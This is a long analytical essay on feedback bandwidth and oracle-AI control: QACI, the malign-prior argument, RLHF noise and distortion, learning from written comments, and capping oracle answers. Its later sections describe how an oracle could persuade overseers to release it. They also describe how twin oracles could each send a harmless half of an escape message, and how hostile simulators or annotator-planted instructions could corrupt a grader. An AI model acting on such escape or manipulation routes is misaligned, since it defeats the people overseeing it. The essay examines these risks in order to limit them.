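An AI that could choose the questions would have an incentive to send whatever file made the user return an easy goal. Leake replies that the designers fix the first question, the users write the later ones, and the formula takes no input from the AI. The user's day also comes before the AI's launch, so the AI can't influence the real person either.

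This reply works for the formal version but less well for the intermediate one, which put a candidate action into each question and asked the user to rate it. An AI that searches for the action with the highest rating is also searching for the file that gets the most favourable reaction, and some files might get it by manipulating the user. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes the same danger in a search through all possible futures, an idea inspired by Christiano's indirect normativity. The search would eventually find futures that seem wonderful on inspection but conceal something terrible. Asking once for a general rule avoids this, since no user has to read the candidates. However, the user could return a rule that submits every action to another query, which would bring the problem back.

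A chain can also break. In Leake's dialogue, one way this could happen is that a truck hits the user during one of the imagined days. If each day had a 1% chance of producing nothing useful, a chain of 365 days would have less than a 3% chance of surviving. Leake proposes running several queries side by side, so that the next users can ignore a failed one and continue from the others. With three users per day and independent failures, the chance of getting through the year rises to 99.96%.

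But the failures aren't fully independent. Every query replays the same stretch of time with the same person, so an illness that began that morning would recur in all of them. The designers can rule out many such accidents by checking that the real day went normally. Shared errors of judgement are harder to deal with. If one user believes a mistaken idea in the notes, the two working alongside will probably believe it too, and all three will pass it on. Leake's dialogue mentions this kind of drift together with the truck, but the proposed solution only deals with files that are visibly incoherent.

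Leake also lists an unsolved problem. Somebody might launch a dangerous AI during one of the imagined days, and that AI could then write the answer itself.

### Planted files

A one-gigabyte file is practically impossible to match by chance, but anyone who has seen the file can copy it. Leake worried in particular about a later AI that fills the universe with fake answers, so that the formula finds one of those instead of the user's.

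The formal version has several defences. If a method of locating a file finds several matches, the formula uses the one closest in time, so an answer from the same day takes precedence over copies made centuries later. Two further files, one produced before the question and one after it, help identify the right moment in the right universe. These files might include Wikipedia, a language model and the AI's own code. The signature must also be computationally infeasible for the AI but feasible for the designers. Leake and Persson suggest using a calculation that needs a quantum computer and restricting the AI to ordinary ones, but they don't specify a function that meets these requirements.

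Leake expected accidental errors of location to do little harm, because the formula averages over many possible locations and the mistaken ones should not all push in the same direction. The intermediate version also kept every rating within fixed limits, so that one wrong location could not outweigh the rest with an enormous rating. Deliberate fakes are more dangerous because they can all favour the same action. Leake hoped to counter them with a better theory of decision-making, or a method of combining ratings that gives no advantage to threats. Leake was also unsure whether a superintelligence elsewhere could forge *any* file if quantum physics gives rise to many worlds, since by generating files at random it could produce each possible one in some branch.

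### An answer that nobody reads

The formula evaluates the final answer without showing it to anyone. The user can supply several candidates, and the formula skips those that aren't valid mathematics or don't rate actions. This catches a missing bracket but not a misplaced minus sign, which could leave an answer that is valid mathematics but ranks the worst action first.

Proponents can reply that the users have plenty of time to check each other's work before anyone submits a final answer. This is a good reason to expect fewer slips, though again only if the users make different errors. The length limit gives no protection against the slips that remain. A person can examine all 1,024 ten-bit answers in a day or so, but would need about four years to read one file of eight billion bits. Since the file may refer to further queries and endless calculations, even a careful reader might not be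 able to tell which action it supports.

### Hostile simulators in a simplicity prior

The formula must weight the possible universes before it can locate a user, and it gives simpler ones more weight. The best-known rule of this kind is the *Solomonoff prior*, which gives each possible computer program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with about a thousand times the weight.

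The rule has well-known problems. The length of a program depends on the choice of computer, and no computer can calculate the prior exactly. The standard responses are that different versions of the prior converge as data come in and that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these two responses are in tension.

Christiano raised a stranger problem involving very short programs that simulate whole universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Given enough time, some simulated universes would probably contain intelligent beings with their own goals.

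In a comment on *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Christiano described what such beings might do. They discover that their physics is a short program, and infer that someone elsewhere may be using a prior that gives their universe weight. They work out which data that person is trying to predict and reproduce it in their own universe, where a short program would be likely to read it, for example in the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter. Their universe now looks like an excellent predictor. When an important decision depends on the prediction, they change the data to get the decision they want.

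The simulators could win because the true explanation is long. It has to describe our universe and then locate one particular camera or file in it. Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so pointing to one of them takes about 166 bits. The simulators can put their copy in a conspicuous place, which takes fewer bits to locate. A civilization that tries this with a probability of only 1% loses about seven bits, so the simulators don't have to be very committed to the plan. In QACI, they would imitate the question file and supply their own answer.

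One critic in the same discussion objected that the simulated beings can't observe which part of their universe the program outputs, so their guesses about it can't be better than chance. Christiano answered that they don't need to know, because they can write to many places at once. They only have to be a more likely source than a single camera on Earth, which is itself very unlikely to be the source.

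Another objection, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?*, is that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can't use it or simulate anyone who does. But a real AI would have to use an approximation too, so the simulators would only need to understand that approximation.

Wyeth (2025) explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that he once rejected the argument because he thought a good prior should be right about how likely we are to be in a simulation, so taking the simulators seriously would be correct reasoning and not an attack. Wyeth now partly agrees with Christiano. In the comments on the post, one reader proposed considering only programs below a certain length and running time. Under that restriction, if some efficient program of 1,000 bits predicts the data perfectly, the total error over all predictions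 can't exceed roughly 1,000 bits. Another reader replied that a hostile program could predict correctly for any length of time and make its errors only when they mattered.

That reply is especially relevant to QACI. The AI acts once, based on an answer that no one will ever observe, so no later data can expose a false one. The intermediate version of the proposal suggested that the simulated user could address the problem by choosing a better decision theory. But the prior determines which universes get the most weight in the search for a user, so hostile simulators might win before any genuine user can make that choice. The same text acknowledged that this earlier stage could go wrong.

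The argument is about civilizations inside hypothetical programs, so nobody can test it, and several of its steps may fail. Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that it depends little on the Solomonoff prior. If that is right, replacing the prior would not be enough to remove the danger.

### Predicting what the user would write

Even if the formula points to the right person, an AI still has to predict what that person would write. Leake argues that it can do this without simulating the universe from the beginning. People make sensible guesses about what their friends would say without simulating any atoms, and a more capable AI should guess better. It could also ask people for help. One reader objected that the scheme would then not work at all until the AI was far more intelligent than people, and that a design that starts working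 gradually would be safer.

Christiano was also optimistic about modelling a person, because a slightly wrong model of a brain makes bad predictions, so observations of the person quickly rule it out. This works for observable behaviour, but a thousand years of imaginary deliberation produces no observations to compare with the model.

Even when somebody can observe the behaviour being predicted, a high score may not show that a model has learned anything about individuals. Suppose a language model reads an interview with each of 1,000 people and then predicts each person's answers to survey questions. If 70% of them give the same answer to a question, the model can be right 70% of the time by predicting that answer for everyone. QACI depends on individual differences to the extent that it matters *which* person the designers choose as the user.

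A survey question also takes only seconds or minutes to answer, while a QACI query requires a day of original work. In a chain of queries, each day's work is the starting point for the next, so a small early error could change all the later work. A more direct test would be to give someone an unfamiliar problem for a day, keep their file secret, and see whether a model could predict its conclusions. Repeating the test for a week, with each day's notes going to a new person, would show how quickly the predictions diverge from the real notes.

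The AI may not need to predict the notes, since it only has to guess which action would score highest. It could be confident that the director would reject an action that kills everyone, without knowing any of the director's reasoning. But the director could have written down the answers to such easy questions beforehand, and the long deliberation is for questions the director can't yet answer.

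## What real people convey in comparisons, ratings and written comments

Companies that train AI models already consult large numbers of real people, mostly by asking which of two outputs is better. These people have seconds or minutes for each question, while the idealized deliberator has a thousand years, and many reply with a single click. Haste, inconsistency and differences of taste reduce how much their replies convey.

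### How fast people communicate

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people turn information into behaviour at about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which is about 10 bits per second because each character of English carries about one bit. Activities that need no typing have similar rates. One competitor in blindfold Rubik's cube took about 5.5 seconds to memorize one of 2⁶⁵ possible positions, or about 12 bits per second.

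These rates count only differences that matter to the task. In a keyboard example from *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. An answer cap would have to count the harder press too if the asker could detect it.

Speech seems much faster. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) studied 17 languages and found that speakers of each convey about 39 bits per second. This figure is the information in a syllable, 5 to 8 bits, multiplied by syllables per second, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research organisation. Zheng and Meister's figure for listening to an English presentation is only 13 bits per second. Much of the gap comes from how the bits are counted. An English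 syllable has about three letters, so 5 to 8 bits per syllable is roughly two bits per letter, twice the figure for typing. The lower figure assumes a listener who uses everything said so far to predict what comes next.

At 10 bits per second, the 27 bits that Christiano thought safe to read take less than three seconds to type, and a 100-word comment takes just under a minute. A yes or no takes much longer than the tenth of a second this rate implies, because the person first has to look at whatever they are judging.

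### A choice between two outputs

The standard way to train an AI on people's choices is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a high reward. An influential early version came from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who wanted to train simulated robots to do things that people can recognize but can't easily define. It works as follows:

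1. The robot moves around in a simulator, and a program cuts short clips from the recording, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to score each moment so that preferred clips get higher totals.
4. The robot practises to raise its predicted score, while new clips go to the person.

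If two clips have total scores R₁ and R₂, the predictor assumes that the person prefers the first with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Chess ratings use the same idea. The difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The person has four possible replies, so each reply carries at most two bits, or one bit if they always pick a side. Christiano and colleagues used 900 such comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips and land upright. At one bit each, the comparisons carry about as much information as 160 words of English, which would not be enough to describe how each joint should move at each moment. The person only had to indicate which attempts were closer to a backflip, because the robot worked out the movements by practising. As in Chaitin's trick for finding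 out which programs halt, the asker does most of the computation.

On eight standard robotics tasks, the method used 700 comparisons and nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because the clips were too short for people to follow.

Christiano and colleagues tried to get more information from each answer by training several reward predictors and asking people to compare the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. Those answers are the hardest to predict and so carry the most bits, but on some tasks choosing pairs this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

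### What inconsistent answers cost

A yes/no answer that is wrong with probability p carries 1 − H(p) bits. Nobody can observe p directly when the question is one of preference, but agreement between annotators gives an estimate. Suppose two annotators each make mistakes with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

a = (1 − p)² + p², which gives p = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

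In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, three experts to a pair, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time. This implies that each expert is wrong about 17% of the time, so a choice carries about 0.34 bits. At the high end, *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% on 300 pairs.

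People also sometimes disagree with their own earlier choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing what they had chosen. They preferred the same answer as before 68% of the time.

| Comparison | Agreement | Implied error rate | Bits per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
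| Same person after three days, first choice "slightly better" | 58.6% | 29% | 0.13 |
| Same person after three days, first choice "much better" | 73.9% | 15% | 0.38 |
| Same person after three days, all choices | 68.0% | 20% | 0.28 |
| Two experts on research reports | 71.4% | 17% | 0.34 |
| Two annotators in *TaP* | about 80% | 11% | 0.49 |

The first three rows come from only ten people, some of whom may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Still, all five figures are less than half a bit. An idealized deliberator who never made a mistake would convey about three times as much per choice as the experts did. If three experts vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time, so the vote carries 0.6 bits, less than twice as much as one expert's choice.

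The paper on research reports treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling on the accuracy of any model trained on these choices. If the experts' disagreements are independent mistakes, this ceiling is too low, because a model that always chose the right answer would match an individual expert about 83% of the time.

Answers can also convey little even when people often agree on them. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) had annotators give yes/no verdicts on translated conversations, and they agreed between 69% and 77% of the time, depending on the language. But about 80% of the verdicts were "yes". Two people who ignored the conversations and said "yes" 80% of the time at random would agree on about 68% of them. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for this kind of chance agreement, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and it was between 0.09 and 0.28 for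 these verdicts. The paper rightly warns that such low values don't mean the annotators were answering at random, but an asker who already expects "yes" still learns very little from hearing it.

Adding a third option, "about the same", raises the most a comparison can convey from 1 bit to 1.6, but it also causes much of the disagreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged the same 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68. This corresponds to about 0.57 bits per choice if the two sides are equally popular. The figure is slightly too high because the analysis left out a sixth annotator who agreed less with the others.

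### A mild majority and an intense minority

Annotators may disagree because they want different things, not only because they make errors, and more careful answers won't remove that kind of disagreement. A choice shows which output a person prefers but not how much they care, so it can be impossible to recover the average preference from people's choices.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how bad this can get. They assume that:

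- Every user assigns each output a value between 0 and 1.
- Each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model of their own. They prefer x to y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), where u is the value they assign and β is the same for everyone. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose what they value more.
- The goal is the highest average value across all users.
- Each user makes one comparison, but the number of users is unlimited.

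The *distortion* of a training method is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case.

Suppose the foundation asks 1,000 people to compare projects, and β is 5. Project A would change the lives of 199 of them, who would get nothing from any other project. The remaining 801 would get nothing from A and a small benefit from any other project.

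| | 199 people | 801 people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 1 | 0 | 0.199 on average |
| Value of any other project | 0 | 0.1 | 0.080 on average |
| Chance of choosing A over another project | 99.3% | 37.8% | 50% |

Project A is worth about two and a half times as much as any other, but it wins exactly half its comparisons. Comparisons between any two of the other projects also split evenly, because nobody prefers either. Even a million answers would therefore carry no information about which project is A. If the list is long, the foundation will almost certainly pick one of the others.

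Gölz and colleagues proved that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The worst-case figure is 2.53 when β is 5 and about 10 when β is 20, so more reliable choices make the worst case worse. People make more mistakes when they hardly care which option they choose, so their mistakes reveal something about how strong their preferences are. An idealized deliberator who always picks the output they value more would give the asker a full bit each time about which of two outputs is better, but no information about how much better it is.

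A second comparison from each person can help. Suppose everyone compares A with B and then A with C, and each person's two choices are independent. A wins both times for about 31% of people, compared with 25% if everyone chose by coin toss, because the same minority picks it twice. But the foundation would need a method that detects this pattern. Neither RLHF nor its main rival in the paper, *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), does this. NLHF searches for a mix of outputs that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons.

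The two methods add different amounts to the unavoidable loss. NLHF's distortion never exceeds the limit above. For large β, RLHF's can be at least twice as high, and it can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the model close to its original behaviour, as it usually does. This is because RLHF fits a single reward to everyone's comparisons. If most of them involve an output the model can hardly ever produce, the reward will mainly fit those comparisons and may rank the outputs the model can produce in the wrong order.

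These are worst cases, and real preferences may lead to much less distortion. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested methods on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, NLHF had an average distortion of 1.28. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08. That method needs to know each person's group, which is a form of shared context. If group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved applies again.

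### Ratings

A rating lets people express strength of preference. On a seven-point scale it carries at most 2.8 bits, and on a scale from 0 to 100 at most 6.7. If the 1,000 people rated every project from 0 to 100 and all used the scale in the same way, the average would put Project A first. But if the majority gave 100 to anything they liked slightly, A would come last.

People also find it hard to rate consistently, so Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons. They tested both comparisons and scores with a program in place of the person, so that neither contained errors. On robotics tasks, a predictor trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained on exact scores, because the rewards varied so much in size. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

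Even an AI grader is inconsistent. When Claude Opus 4.1 repeatedly graded the same short story out of 100 in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), its scores had a standard deviation of four or five points. With that much noise, a score can carry at most about 2.4 bits of information about a story, even if the stories' scores spread evenly over the whole scale, because most of the 101 possible scores are too close together to tell apart.

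To train a language model on ratings, a program has the model write several outputs for the same prompt, then makes every word of the above-average outputs a little more likely and every word of the rest a little less likely. Each rating applies to the whole output, so a story with a good opening and a bad ending gets a middling rating that gives no information about either part. Training on many outputs can still distinguish good passages from bad ones, but this takes a lot of samples.

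A model can learn a lot from very short signals if it gets enough of them. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school word problems, using only whether each final answer was right. With four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and three passes through the set, the model received at most 90,000 bits of feedback. Training could change only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. (A table in the paper uses an 88% baseline from another study, which would make the gain much smaller.) Training the same 13 numbers on written solutions raised accuracy only to 83%.

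Morris and colleagues suggest that written solutions contain far more bits than right-or-wrong verdicts, but that nothing shows the model which of those bits matter. A verdict matters by definition, and over repeated attempts the signal from whatever correlates with success adds up while the rest cancels out. A program checked the answers in this study without error, but real people's verdicts would be noisier.

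### Marks on parts of an output

Marks can show where the problem is. In a story of 60 sentences, pointing to the worst one conveys about six bits, and marking every sentence as good or bad conveys up to 60 bits. If 10% of the sentences are bad, scattered at random, the marks convey about 28 bits on average. A training method can apply each mark to the words it covers instead of applying one score to the whole story.

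Some faults can't be marked because they aren't in any sentence, as when a report on a medicine leaves out a serious side effect. Others arise only from several passages together, like the false impression of Ebert's film review that no short quotation could correct. A mark also gives no reason, so a bad mark on a joke doesn't show a model whether the joke was offensive or just not funny.

A person or program can also mark properties of an answer instead of passages. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses a language model to turn people's choices into a list of properties, such as whether an answer makes unwarranted assumptions about the user. One run produced twelve properties. The program scores both answers on each property and learns from people's choices how much weight to give each one. On 291 pairs where the person had a clear preference, it predicted the choice 72.8% of the time, compared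 with 59.6% for a language model that judged the answers directly. The people supplied only comparisons, so the list is the language model's guess at their reasons.

### Written comments

A written comment carries about 550 bits per 100 words and can explain what is wrong and how to fix it, but only to a reader that understands it. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had language models revise their outputs in response to comments, in order to use the improved versions as training examples. They first tested whether models could follow comments at all by asking them to remove up to three specific offensive words from a sentence. Only the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded more than a negligible share of the time.

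Later methods rely on models that process text much better. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) treats a comment rather like the caption of a picture. The model learns what kind of answer tends to receive what kind of comment, and can then produce an answthat fits a favourable comment. This method doesn't require anyone to reduce the comment to a number.

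Ye and Benton compared comments with scores. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores for on the order of 100,000 stories raised the model's average score by 39 points. They then tried to get the same improvement with fewer expert judgements. Their method trains a weaker model to grade like the expert, uses this grader to train the story writer, and updates the grader with new expert judgements during training.

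| What the substitute grader learned from | Stories graded by the expert | Share of the 39-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only its original instructions | none for training | 8% |
| Written grading guidelines based on expert comments | about 3,000 | up to 35% |
| Comments and scores | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | about 80% |
| Comments without scores | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | about 80% |
| Comments and scores | 20,000, then 10,000 per update | 100% |

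They also trained a grader on the scores alone, with as many stories as in the last row. The writer's real quality began to fall within 200 training steps of every update. When the grader already had the comments, adding the scores did not help.

In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for AI safety experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Training on comments and scores recovered the full improvement with a tenth as many expert judgements. Written guidelines recovered 35% of the improvement, no better than the 39% from the substitute grader's original instructions.

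These results favour comments, but by less than the difference in capacity. Even a 100-word comment has more than 200 times the capacity of a score, while comments reduced the number of judgements by a factor of 3 to 20. Part of the benefit may also come from how the graders worked rather than from the extra information, because those that learned from comments wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, while the scores-only grader had to produce a number directly. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and a simulated expert may be more consistent than a real one.

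### What a short signal leaves out and a long one lets in

A model trained on short signals can exploit gaps in what those signals convey. In one of the 2017 experiments, the reward predictor for the video game Pong learned only from comparisons made at the start of training. Some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going endlessly. The early clips had taught the predictor to penalize missing the ball, but apparently not to reward winning points.

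More bits would not necessarily have fixed this. The normal version of the method collected comparisons throughout training, so people saw each new strategy as it appeared. An asker with a fixed total budget should therefore save some of it for behaviour that doesn't exist yet. Even this may not be enough, because each update corrected Ye and Benton's scores-only grader but the writer soon found new weaknesses in it.

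One sentence of a comment can fill such gaps ("try to win points"), but the reader also gets the rest of the comment. Even accurate, well-meant text can make a model's work worse. In the experiment with ChatGPT users, people compared pairs of answers, one of which came from a model that had received nine notes about them. When the model was encouraged to use the notes as much as possible, people preferred the answer written without them by 49% to 35%. The notes were background facts rather than comments, but both require the model to decide which parts of a text are relevant.

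A comment can also contain instructions, so a hostile annotator might write that any story mentioning a certain company deserves full marks. Ye and Benton's experts were all honest, so their experiments don't show how often this would work, but their method puts written guidelines into the grader's prompt and depends on the grader following them. Scheurer's early test suggests that models able to benefit from comments are also vulnerable to hostile ones, because the models that could use comments were the ones that could carry out a written request. A hostile choice between two outputs can only push the reward one way or the other on that pair, although an annotator who makes thousands of such choices can still do a lot of damage.

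Ye and Benton's design limits this exposure because only the grader learns from the comments. The model that writes the stories receives only a number for each story, so instructions in a comment can't reach it directly. Those instructions can still corrupt the grader, which would then send the model thousands of short, individually harmless scores that all push it in the wrong direction.

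## How far a short answer limits a hostile deliberator

Nearly everyone who gave feedback in those experiments was trying to help. Designs for oracle AI account for the possibility that the deliberator wants to do harm, and some rely on short answers to protect against this.

### From a sealed box to a list of permitted answers

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied ways of controlling an oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. They saw no strong reason for AI to stop at human intelligence, and controlling a superintelligent system in general had proved harder than expected. They hoped an oracle would be easier to control, but found that it also raised considerable difficulties.

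The main difficulty is that people act on answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another, who played the supervisor, to let the oracle out. The oracle players succeeded surprisingly often, even though they had only human abilities.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore modeled the worst case, in which the oracle gets the highest possible reward for escaping and at least one of the messages it could send would lead to its release. A sufficiently intelligent oracle will find and send that message. Their two proposed remedies are to remove the message from the oracle's options and to remove the oracle's reason to send it.

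The first design is the *low-bandwidth oracle*, which has to pick its answer from a list of permitted ones. The most extreme version can only reply "yes" or "no". For more general questions, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and permit only shorter ones. Nobody knows this length, so careful designers may have to settle for a much smaller list.

A short list is not enough if the oracle can plan ahead. An oracle that maximizes its total reward over many questions might give answers that are each harmless but together lead to its escape. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require an *episodic* reward. The oracle receives its whole reward for an answer before the next question arrives, and nothing later affects it.

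This requirement is hard to guarantee. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the work, one reader imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same escape message until somebody reads it. Armstrong replied that an oracle with an episodic reward has no interest in the long term. The reader asked whether this assumed that the AI would behave well. Armstrong answered that the designers supply the reward and can train the oracle one episode at a time. That determines what the oracle is rewarded for, but a trained system may pursue something else.

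### Questions whose answers survive being announced

A low-bandwidth oracle can still give answers that come true only because people act on them. Suppose investors ask which share on a list will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R = (N − r) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of shares and r is the rank of the one the oracle named. The best share earns a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0.

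Suppose that share A would rise by 5% if the oracle said nothing, share B by 4%, and all others by less. If being named adds half a percentage point, B could reach only 4.5%, so A is the only answer that earns the full reward. If being named adds three points, B would reach 7% and beat A. Either answer would come true if given, so the oracle could choose between them for its own reasons. If naming any one of 32 shares would put it in first place, the oracle would have five bits of free choice while still always being right.

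Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if the answer that would be best when the oracle stays silent is still the best when it speaks:

arg max E[R(o) | silence] = arg max E[R(o)]

Here o ranges over the permitted answers, and "arg max" means the answer with the highest expected reward. The question about shares passes this test when an announcement has a small effect and fails when it has a large one. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

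An oracle's choice of grant is hard to judge because the foundation funds whatever project the oracle names. Comparing that project with a randomly chosen one helps, since both receive money. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask oracles, Armstrong applied this method to a list of a million AI safety projects, with a judgement after one year.

The judgement can be entirely subjective, so the oracle can help with goals that nobody can define. But a project that impresses its judges without succeeding will score as well as one that succeeds.

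### Two safe halves of a dangerous answer

An asker who wants a ten-bit answer could get the first five bits from one oracle and the last five from another. Suppose funding the project with code 417 would eventually lead to the oracles' release, and the foundation hasn't noticed. In binary, 417 is 0110100001, so the first oracle sends 01101 and the second sends 00001.

Each half is one of 32 messages that the foundation has checked and found harmless. At 30 seconds per message, checking both lists takes about half an hour. But the halves can combine in 1,024 ways, and nobody has examined the combinations. The oracles don't have to communicate to coordinate their answers. If they are copies of one program and both know the question, each can work out which combination leads to release and send its own half. If several combinations would work, both can choose the lowest-numbered one.

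Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to check the first half before asking for the second. The asker verifies the first oracle's answer, rewards that oracle and shuts it down before starting the next one. The first oracle then has nothing to gain from a message that becomes harmful later.

This works for questions with parts that someone can check separately. Suppose engineers are looking for a break in a cable. One oracle names one of 32 sections, and the engineers test the signal at both ends of it. A second oracle then names one of 32 points within that section. A grant decision doesn't divide this way. The first half of the code for project 417 places the best project among projects 416 to 447, and the foundation could confirm this only by comparing those 32 projects with the other 992.

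The foundation could instead ask, for example, which group of 32 has the best average, and test the answer by funding a few projects from each group. This answer would be easier to check but worse, because the best project may belong to a mediocre group.

### How risk grows with each bit

A simple calculation shows how much protection a cap gives. Let S stand for everything about the situation that the asker doesn't know, such as which projects are dangerous and how the staff would react to each answer. For each permitted answer y, let R(y) be the set of situations in which acting on y would lead to harm. Assume that any answer fixed in advance, without looking at the situation, would lead to harm with probability at most p:

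P(S ∈ R(y)) ≤ p for every y

A hostile deliberator knows the situation before it chooses. In the worst case, it does harm whenever *any* permitted answer would do harm. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, and an n-bit cap permits 2ⁿ answers, so

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(S ∈ R(y)) ≤ 2ⁿ p

The calculation makes no assumption about how intelligent the deliberator is. Each added bit doubles the limit on the risk:

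| Answer cap | Limit on risk if p is one in a million | Limit on risk if p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.0002% | 0.0000002% |
| 5 bits | 0.003% | 0.000003% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 20 bits | no guarantee | 0.1% |
| 27 bits | no guarantee | 13% |
| 30 bits | no guarantee | no guarantee |

For a 20-bit answer and a p of one in a million, the formula gives an upper limit of 105%, which rules nothing out. Picking one project from Armstrong's list of a million takes almost exactly 20 bits. For the 27 bits that Christiano felt fairly safe reading, keeping the risk below 1% would require a p of less than one in 13 billion.

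The true risk equals the limit when no situation makes more than one answer harmful, but it may be lower. If each of the 2²⁰ answers independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, at least one would be harmful about 65% of the time. At the other extreme, the same rare situations might make every answer harmful, for example because an employee is determined to release the oracle whatever it says. The deliberator's choice then makes no difference and the risk stays at p.

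The benefit of a longer answer from an honest oracle grows much more slowly than this, roughly with the square root of the number of bits if project quality follows a bell curve. The foundation can therefore reduce its exposure with a modest loss of benefit by drawing 32 of its 1,024 projects at random and letting the oracle choose only among those. An honest oracle's pick would then be about 2.1 standard deviations above average instead of 3.3. If exactly one project on the full list is disastrous, a hostile oracle has only a 1 in 32 chance of being able to choose it.

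In statistics, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies the same inequality to analysts who look at a data set, choose their next test based on what they saw, and run it on the same data. Their conclusions may then reflect accidents of the sample. Suppose that each possible second test, if chosen in advance, would give a misleading result with probability at most β. If the first analysis has only |Y| possible outputs, the second test will give a misleading result with probability at most |Y| × β. The data correspond to the asker's situation, the output of the first analysis to the oracle's answer, and a misleading result to harm.

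Dwork and colleagues also showed that when there are several answers, the numbers of possible outputs multiply. Two five-bit answers give 2⁵ × 2⁵ × p, the same as one ten-bit answer, so the limit depends on the total number of bits, not the cap on each answer. Here p is the risk from a fixed *pair* of answers, so a foundation that has tested five-bit messages only one at a time doesn't know its value.

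A limit on the *average* information in an answer is much weaker. With an average of k bits, Dwork and colleagues point out, the probability of harm can be as high as

k / (2 log₂(1/p))

For one bit and a p of one in a million, this is 2.5%, compared with 0.0002% for a strict one-bit cap. The oracle can give the expected answer nearly every time and save a long, precisely chosen message for the rare occasion when it would do damage, which hardly raises the average. So an asker who saves bits by using replies of different lengths, as a Huffman code does, has to count every possible reply, including the long ones.

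Counting whole conversations can also help the asker. In SparseValidate, a method from the same paper, an analyst puts yes/no questions to a reserved set of data. If nearly all the answers are as expected, the whole exchange can be described briefly and reveals little about the data. The foundation could similarly ask an oracle 100 yes/no questions, expecting "yes" each time, and stop at the second "no". This allows only 5,051 different conversations, or about 12 bits instead of 100. With p at one in a million, the risk is at most about 0.5%.

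### Why the starting risk is hard to know

All these figures depend on p. The derivation uses only the sum of the risks over all the answers, so knowing the average risk is enough. The foundation could estimate this average by repeatedly picking an answer at random, acting on it and recording whether harm followed. To be 95% confident that the average is below one in a million, it would need about three million trials with no harm. Each trial would mean funding a random project and waiting years for its effects.

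Past trials may also be a poor guide. If the foundation comes to trust its oracle, it may act on answers it would once have questioned, which raises p even if the list stays the same. New technology can make a project dangerous even if it was harmless when someone checked it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's estimate of the shortest harmful message involves a cruder version of the same guess, because it treats p as zero below a certain length.

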